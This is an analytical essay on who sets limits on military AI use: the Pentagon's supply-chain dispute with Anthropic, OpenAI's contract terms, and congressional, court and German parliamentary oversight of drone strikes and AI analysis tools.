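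A supplier that can't see how its product is used has to ask, and the Pentagon held such a question against Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad, which media reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, wrote that the episode raised doubts about whether the company would disable its software. By then, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

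### How the dispute escalated

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered that every AI contract include the same condition. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining limits but kept the two on autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to agree. If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential.

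Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. The formal notice arrived on 4 March. That day Michael also wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about a draft contract.

### The court rulings so far

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, set aside the designation under the first statute, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. Lin found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for publicly criticising it and had denied the company a hearing beforehand. The Pentagon's written case was a four-page memo. The Pentagon had also largely dropped the claim that Anthropic could get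 into Claude through a back door. Lin noted that nobody disputed the Pentagon's right to buy from someone else.

The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one. It applied a broader 2018 law, which covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function. The majority held that motive doesn't matter. It accepted that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but noted that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't use the same version forever. It also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulation.

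Judge Karen Henderson dissented. In the statute, "manipulate" appears beside words such as "sabotage", so she thought it covered deception and subversion, not a company that openly enforces its contract. Her reading seems better, because every restriction on use denies a buyer some function, and the majority's reading could therefore make ordinary licence terms count as a national-security risk. The majority's best point is that a soldier whose software refuses an order is in trouble whatever the supplier's motive.

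Only the designation under the 2018 law therefore remains in force. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take it, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

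### What other companies accepted

Semafor's *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* reports that Google and xAI agreed to "all lawful use" on GenAI.mil and removed some of the restrictions built into their models. OpenAI also agreed to "all lawful use" but initially offered the same ChatGPT that civilians use, with its usual refusals.

On 27 February, the day of Trump's order, OpenAI signed an agreement covering classified networks. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) rules out using its technology to carry out mass domestic surveillance, direct autonomous weapons, or make high-stakes automated decisions. The published contract is weaker. It permits "all lawful purposes" and bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Directive 3000.09 allows some autonomous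 weapons, so this clause is less restrictive than OpenAI's own rule.

OpenAI says the government could not loosen these terms by changing its policies, because the contract refers to the rules as they stood when it was signed. But the published passage dates the directive only in a sentence about testing. The sentence about human control refers to department policy without a date, and Trump ordered a revision of the directive three months later. The full contract may settle this, but OpenAI has not published it.

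OpenAI's technical arrangements are more convincing. It runs the models on cloud servers, operates its own safety software and has engineers with security clearances working alongside the government. If this works as described, OpenAI can see far more than Anthropic could, and it still controls something the Pentagon needs. It also argues that a fully autonomous weapon would have to carry the model on board, which a cloud-only contract rules out. That is plausible when an enemy is jamming a drone's signals, but less so when the signals are clear. In 2001 a crew in Virginia fired a missile over Afghanistan through a satellite link, and software on a distant server could use the same kind of link.

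These arrangements also make the Pentagon's case against Anthropic look weaker. Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic could alter its model during an operation. Yet the Pentagon allows OpenAI to update its safety software while that software is in use, which gives OpenAI more power to interfere than Anthropic had. The Pentagon presumably trusted OpenAI more because the company had agreed to all lawful uses. The dispute therefore seems to have been mainly about who sets the limits.

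The Pentagon may have wanted fewer technical limits as well. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract document that called for models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says this was a draft, that it rejected the phrase and that the signed contract omits it. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the final version, then withdrew the confirmation. The government has blacked out the corresponding section of the later agreement for classified networks, so outsiders can't check what replaced the phrase.

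### Whether companies or governments should set the limits

The Pentagon argues that voters choose the president, Congress makes the laws, and nobody elected Anthropic. Hegseth accused the company of seeking "veto power" over military operations. The appeals court's majority agreed that weighing the risks was a job for the president and the defense secretary. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, adds a practical concern about the uncertainty created when a company reserves control over software the military depends on. Michael testified that Anthropic had suggested in December 2025 that officials could call it for permission to make an exception. If his account is accurate, that was a poor arrangement for wartime.

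Some critics of military AI share the objection to corporate power. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, told The Intercept that it was worrying to let private companies make decisions about warfare that are a state's responsibility.

The companies mainly argue that the law was written for older technology. An agency may lawfully buy location records and other personal data from commercial brokers. Such purchases mattered less when an analyst could study only a few people at a time, but an AI model could assemble the records into profiles of millions. Every step could be legal, even though no legislature had ever approved the result. Anthropic told the Pentagon that existing law "was not written to address" such profiling.

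Anthropic also argued that it knew where Claude was likely to fail, and it did not think the model was reliable enough for autonomous weapons, much as an aircraft maker might refuse to certify a wing for a heavier load. This is the more modest claim and probably the stronger one, because it requires no view about how to fight a war. But the Pentagon and its contractors test each new model themselves and could reasonably say that the final judgement is theirs.

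The Pentagon is right that a democracy should not depend on company policies to restrain its army. But its alternative, an "all lawful uses" clause, depends on the law setting a stable limit. The government's own lawyers largely decide what is lawful in targeted killing, often in secret, and presidents have repeatedly rewritten the policies that supplement the law. A new legal opinion could therefore widen a tool's role without anyone changing the contract or telling the supplier. Anthropic's limits stayed the same when the government's view of the law changed. But Google and OpenAI have loosened their own policies when they chose, so a company's limit may be no more stable than the law.

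### Whether a limit survives a change of supplier

In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, Vincent (2026) quotes Michael as saying in September that about 90% of the Pentagon's classified AI work had moved to other models. All the Maven work had moved months before, and Maven's users now had ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. Anthropic's limits had lasted about two years, but they stopped applying to that work when the Pentagon replaced Claude.

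Replacing a supplier still took time. Claude had been the only such model on the Pentagon's classified networks, and Michael said that adding others was not as simple as turning them on. According to CSIS, he said the Pentagon would "never again" rely on one model. Using several suppliers is sensible, since a single one can also fail or fall behind, but the next company to refuse a use will have less bargaining power because its competitors will already be installed.

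Google's departure from Maven had even less effect, since other companies took over its work. A limit would last longer if all the main suppliers insisted on it. OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer OpenAI's terms to every AI company, which might have set a common standard, but those terms already included "all lawful purposes". The treatment of Anthropic makes a stricter standard less likely. Henderson warned that, under the appeals court's ruling, Anthropic's replacement must agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. A large AI company can afford to lose a $200 million contract, but Anthropic told the court that the wider restrictions could cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026.

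Anthropic's refusal had some effect on the terms its competitors negotiated. On 2 March, three days after announcing its agreement, OpenAI published new language that prohibited deliberate surveillance of Americans, including through commercially purchased personal data. The company also said the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, could not use its services without a new agreement. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026) noted the next day that the two sides had reportedly not yet signed the revision. The new language covers one of the two uses Anthropic refused to allow, and the Pentagon might never have had to discuss that use publicly if Anthropic had quietly signed.

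## Oversight by legislatures, inspectors and courts

When an Anthropic executive asked how the military had used Claude, the Pentagon held the question against the company. Legislators, inspectors and judges can ask such questions with more protection, and the law entitles them to some answers. How much they can achieve depends on how early they learn that a tool's role has changed and on what powers they have to act.

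### What the intelligence committees learn about covert action

The CIA's drone strikes in Pakistan were covert action, in which the United States intends to hide its role. The National Security Act requires the president to report each finding authorizing a covert action to the House and Senate intelligence committees, normally before the operation begins. In extraordinary circumstances, the president may tell only the party leaders in each chamber and the senior member from each party on each committee, eight people in all. A president who tells nobody in Congress beforehand must inform the committees "in a timely fashion" and explain the delay.

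The act also requires the president to notify the committees of any significant change in a covert action and any significant new undertaking under an existing finding. Congress later listed signs that an undertaking is significant, such as a serious risk to life or a need for wider authority. This is a good rule for catching a change of role because it can apply even if the CIA buys nothing new. Signature strikes risked lives and widened the set of people the CIA could fire at, so they should have counted as significant.

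But the president decides what counts as significant, and the operation can go ahead even if the committees object. Members can question officials in private or try to cut the operation's funding from the secret part of the budget, but they can't explain their objections to voters while the operation is classified.

The public record does not show when the committees learned of signature strikes. Dianne Feinstein, who then chaired the Senate committee, said in February 2013 that it received details shortly after every strike and that its staff had held 35 monthly meetings to review strike records, including video. Those meetings must have begun in early 2010, nearly six years after the first strike in Pakistan and about two years after signature strikes started. Such meetings are serious scrutiny, but they are better suited to finding a mistaken strike than to questioning the standard of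 evidence used for all strikes. The committees also did not read the Office of Legal Counsel's memoranda on Anwar al-Aulaqi until February 2013, more than a year after his death.

Congressional committees were more effective when they saw the exact wording early. Their questions about Reagan's "good faith" finding of August 1985 helped get it replaced within nine months. By contrast, in its letters of July 2001, the Air Force told members of Congress only about a "demonstration".

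Inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of government agencies, can read files that few legislators see. The CIA's inspector general wrote the 2004 report on abuses in the agency's secret prisons. The Pentagon's inspector general published an evaluation of Project Maven in January 2022, but examined only how officials managed the contracts. The Army had been testing Maven for targeting since 2020, so an inspector who compared its uses with those in Robert Work's 2017 memo would have found a large difference. Inspectors general are easier to remove than judges. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others.

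### The suit to stop the killing of Anwar al-Aulaqi

In January 2010 the Washington Post reported that al-Aulaqi was on a military list of Americans to kill or capture, and a few months later it reported that he was on a CIA list too. On 30 August his father, Nasser al-Aulaqi, sued the president, the defense secretary and the director of the CIA.

In *Al-Aulaqi v. Obama* (2010), the father asked the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia to forbid the killing unless his son posed a "concrete, specific, and imminent threat" that only lethal force could stop. He also asked for the criteria the government used when deciding to kill an American. David Barron had signed the main legal memorandum six weeks earlier, but the government would neither confirm nor deny that it had authorised the killing, so the father had to rely on press reports that quoted unnamed officials.

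Judge John Bates dismissed the suit on 7 December because he concluded that the court had no power to hear it. He therefore left unanswered two questions he had raised: how the government could need a judge's approval to spy on an American abroad but not to kill one, and how a judge could assess a threat as it developed and decide whether force was justified.

One obstacle was standing, the rule that a person must have a sufficient stake in a case to bring it. A relative can sue as someone's "next friend", but Georgetown Law's *al-Aulaqi v. Obama (D.D.C. Dec. 7, 2010) (dismissing suit)* explains that the person must be unable to go to court himself and the relative must be truly dedicated to his interests. Bates found that al-Aulaqi's father met neither requirement. The government had said that the law would forbid it to use lethal force against al-Aulaqi if he surrendered peacefully, so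 in theory al-Aulaqi could have sued for himself. Al-Aulaqi had also said publicly that he would never surrender, which made it doubtful that he wanted an American court's help.

Bates also held that at least some of the issues were political questions, which the Constitution leaves to Congress and the president. *Judge Bates Dismisses Al-Aulaqi Case* (Opinio Juris, 2010) quotes him acknowledging the "somewhat unsettling nature" of this conclusion.

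The ruling on standing seems harsh, since a man hiding from missiles takes a risk whenever he contacts a lawyer. Bates had better reason to hesitate over the order the father wanted, because a commander with al-Aulaqi in view could not realistically wait for a hearing on whether capture was possible. Still, the father sued 13 months before the strike, so the court had warning but lacked the power to intervene.

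In April 2014 another judge in the same court also dismissed a suit over the deaths of three Americans in Yemen in 2011, including al-Aulaqi and his 16-year-old son, Abdulrahman.

### How the main memorandum became public

The courts had more success in getting documents released. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request government records and sue if an agency refuses. The ACLU and the New York Times both sued, lost before a trial judge in January 2013 and won on appeal in April 2014. On 23 June 2014, the government released a partly blacked-out copy of the memorandum that Barron had signed in July 2010 (ACLU, 2014).

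The appeals court ordered the release of Barron's memo largely because officials had already defended its reasoning in speeches and released the white paper. This gives officials a reason not to discuss a programme at all, since they then have a better chance of keeping its legal basis secret. The memo's release let outsiders find weak points in Barron's argument, but it did not change any rule on targeted killing.

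The same law may work faster for the strikes on alleged drug boats, which began in September 2025. The ACLU reports that on 14 October 2026 the government agreed to let the judge review the secret opinion privately, but asked him to reconsider other parts of his order. The families of two Trinidadian men who died in one of the strikes are suing under a law on deaths at sea.

### Germany's separate decisions on acquiring and arming a drone

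Germany is the closest thing to a comparison, because its parliament, the Bundestag, treated the decision to acquire a drone that could carry weapons as separate from the decision to arm it. *Heron TP in Israel German government arms its drones* (2022) traces the debate from a public hearing in the Bundestag's defence committee in 2014. According to Shephard Media's *Germany bites the bullet and arms Heron TPs*, the defence ministry decided in 2016 to lease the Heron TP, a large Israeli drone.

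In March 2018 the governing Christian Democrats and Social Democrats agreed that the Bundestag would decide on weapons only after a detailed legal and ethical assessment. The ministry also had to work out how it would use them. That year parliament approved the lease of five aircraft for €717 million over nine years, plus €176 million for basing them in Israel. The agreement, signed in June, limited Germany to unarmed reconnaissance.

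The ministry held hearings on armed drones in 2020. The pandemic kept the public out, and most participants favoured arming the drones. Supporters argued that armed drones could protect German camps and convoys. Critics replied that no German soldier had died from hostile action since 2014.

The budget and defence committees were due to decide at the end of that year, but the Social Democrats backed out. Olaf Scholz, a Social Democrat and then finance minister, did not forward the ministry's request to the committees. In December the FDP-Fraktion (2020), the parliamentary group of a liberal opposition party, proposed arming the drones quickly, but the plan stayed on hold.

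A new coalition led by Scholz took office in December 2021. Overt Defense (2022) notes that its coalition agreement included arming the drones. On 6 April 2022 the budget committee approved 140 missiles for €152 million, and the defence committee also gave its consent. Bloomberg's *German Coalition Agrees on $166 Million Budget to Arm Drones* (2022) reports that 60 of the missiles were for training and that the meeting was closed to the public. The approval had several conditions:

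- the Bundestag must explicitly approve any combat use, mission by mission;
- crews must be stationed in the area where the drones operate;
- targeted killing is prohibited;
- the government must draft binding rules for using the drones, and the defence and foreign affairs committees must approve them.

AFP's *Germany to get weaponised drones for the first time* (2022) links the decision to Russia's invasion of Ukraine six weeks earlier. The coalition had committed itself before the invasion, though the invasion probably made the decision easier.

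#### What the separation achieved

Germany gained four years to debate what the missiles were for, and the debate resulted in a ban on targeted killing. In the United States, neither the treaty lawyers nor the "new start" rule had required anyone to consider that question. The German rule on where crews must sit would also prevent them from flying armed drones from another continent, as the CIA did in 2001.

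In *Verteidigungspolitische Volte der SPD ist und bleibt unglaubwürdig*, Frei (2022) welcomed the missiles on behalf of the opposition Christian Democrats but called the conditions a declaration of mistrust in the armed forces. The conditions are less burdensome than Frei suggests, because the Bundestag decides before a mission, not each time a crew wants to fire.

However, the decision to lease had made the decision to arm much easier. The German government's December 2022 answer to parliament, *Bewaffnete unbemannte Luftfahrzeuge für die Bundeswehr*, states that all the leased drones were designed to carry weapons. The ministry had also chosen the missile in 2018, when the question of arming was supposedly open. By 2022 the missiles cost about a sixth of what Germany had already agreed to pay for the lease and the base, so opponents were arguing against a modest addition to a system that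 was already largely paid for.

The separate decision also did not cover laser target marking, which gave the Predator its first role in strikes in 1999. The "unarmed" Heron TP carried a similar laser marker, and Germany could have used it in the same way without deciding to arm the drone, unless the lease's limit to reconnaissance ruled that out.

On 19 May 2022 the Bundestag's budget committee decided, without another long debate, that the Eurodrone, the Heron TP's planned successor, should be armed too. As of December 2022, the government expected the first armed Heron TPs in mid-2024 and planned to ask parliament for the Eurodrone's missiles in 2027 or 2028. The Bundestag can still refuse the missiles or change the conditions, but a future majority could also drop the ban on targeted killing.

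Germany could wait because few of its soldiers were in danger. An American committee that tried to delay the armed Predator for four years after September 2001 would have faced enormous pressure to give way.

### Which rules would reach an AI agent that only analyses

A parliament can vote on whether to fit a drone with missiles, but an AI agent that summarises reports has no equivalent hardware to vote on. Most of the US rules that might apply to it depend on where people use it and what they intend to do with its answers.

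| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Would it reach an agent that only analyses? |
|---|---|---|
| Public inventories of government AI | In force | Yes in most civilian agencies, but generally not in defence or intelligence |
| National security memorandum of 2024 | Rescinded in June 2026 | Its rules did |
| Replacement policy for national security systems | Due by 3 September 2026 | Probably |
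| Defence act for fiscal year 2026 | In force | Yes, under its tracking and assessment rules |
| House committee's draft for 2027 | Not yet law | Yes, if the agent is intended to influence the use of force |
| Senate committee's draft for 2027 | Not yet law | Probably only if the agent helps select targets |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons | Aiming for rules by 2028 | Almost certainly not |

#### Public inventories

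Under a December 2020 executive order, most federal agencies must publish a yearly list of the ways they use AI. The lists for 2024 had more than 1,700 entries. If a civilian agency uses an agent to analyse benefit claims, the public can at least find out that the agent exists. But the Pentagon does not have to list individual uses, and the intelligence agencies are exempt.

Even a complete inventory could fail to show a change of role. An entry such as "summarises incident reports" would still be true after investigators started making arrests based on the summaries. Each entry would need to state who uses the output and which decisions it affects.

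#### The 2024 memorandum and its replacement

President Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 came with a framework for the agencies that the public inventories mostly leave out. The framework prohibited using AI to track people solely because they exercised their constitutional rights, or to infer someone's religion from biometric data alone. It also barred agencies from removing people from decisions about using nuclear weapons, and from using AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and human oversight.

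The framework prohibited agencies from distributing intelligence reports based solely on AI output unless they warned readers. Such a warning would have been useful for the machine-generated intelligence that Maven was due to send to commanders. The framework also required agencies to keep an inventory of their high-impact uses of AI.

The June 2026 memorandum rescinded all this. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) calls Biden's memorandum "outdated" and blames it for "ideological mandates" and for making the military dependent on single suppliers. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*, by the privacy group EPIC, objects that the new document gives agencies little idea of how to protect people's rights. But Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) interprets the administration's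 June directives as a more cautious turn after it had placed relatively few limits on AI companies. The two readings are compatible because Klare compares the directives with Trump's earlier policy, while EPIC compares them with Biden's.

The new memorandum forbids "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", which adds little to existing law. The White House also ordered a replacement policy, which must include reporting requirements and should be as consistent with the civilian rules as appropriate. The policy could bring back inventories of some kind, but the memorandum does not require anyone to publish them.

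#### The annual defence bills

The defence act for 2026, which Congress passed in December 2025, already covers some analysis agents. According to Lawfare, it requires each intelligence agency to track the safety, lawfulness and effectiveness of the AI systems it buys or builds. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* describes another provision, which requires the Pentagon to set up a way to assess its AI models, including a process for reviewing and approving individual uses. This is the most promising rule now in force, because a new use could need approval even if the model has not changed. But if the approved use is defined too broadly, for example as "intelligence support", new uses would fall within it and need no further approval. The act also gives Congress more information about autonomous weapons, including the Pentagon's legal analysis, but that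 provision would not cover a system that only does analysis.

The House Armed Services Committee's draft for 2027 goes further. It covers AI "intended to support, recommend, or materially influence" operational decisions about using force, according to the text quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. This would include Maven's list of strike options and probably its shared map, whether or not they count as weapons. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called the proposal a "big change". William Bender, a retired Air Force general, supported oversight but worried that the Pentagon would be slow to loosen the restrictions as the technology improved.

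The word "intended" leaves the same gap here as it does in directive 3000.09, because Maven's founders could have denied that they planned to use it for targeting. A rule that applied whenever a commander used the output to plan a strike would be harder to avoid.

The Senate committee's draft concentrates on autonomous weapons and target selection. Liang reports that it would require systems that operators can supervise and stop. The draft would ban AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. A separate section would make the Pentagon study whether using AI erodes essential military skills, which could reveal whether officers are losing the ability to check an agent's work. Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, noted in mid-October that the full House had passed its bill, while the Senate's version had passed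 only in committee. Legislators were still arguing over the bill's contents in early December.

#### Less information from the Pentagon's AI office

Congress and the public need to know whom to ask about a system, and this has become harder to find out. After a presidential order in September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office became the Super Intelligence Office. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, found in November that the office's redesigned website named only its head, Cameron Stanley, and his deputy.

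Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who was running Maven, although Feinberg had promised in March that accountability for it would be clear. An anonymous source told Vincent that Colonel Molly Solsbury no longer ran it and that several other senior posts were vacant. Savan Kong, a former Pentagon official, accepted that reorganisations are normal but said that who runs Maven "isn't a minor detail".

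The missing names may be a temporary effect of the reorganisation, and congressional committees can ask for them in private. But reporters and researchers uncovered much of what the public knows about Maven, and they depend more on published information than committees do.

#### The UN talks

On 21 November 2026 governments meeting in Geneva agreed to work on international rules for autonomous weapons. Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) presented the outcome as an agreement to develop rules, though it quoted a diplomat who said military powers had imposed many obstacles. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, instead emphasised that the 128 countries had no mandate to negotiate a treaty, because Russia had blocked formal negotiations. Both descriptions are accurate. The countries will draft rules, but The Science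 Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026) reports that they have not decided whether the rules will be legally binding.

Even a binding treaty would probably not cover an agent that only analyses, because the talks concern weapons that can select and attack targets without human intervention. If an agent recommended a target and an officer approved it within seconds, the system would normally fall outside that category. A strict treaty could encourage armies to keep a person in the process for appearance's sake, unless it also required them to give that person the time and information to refuse.
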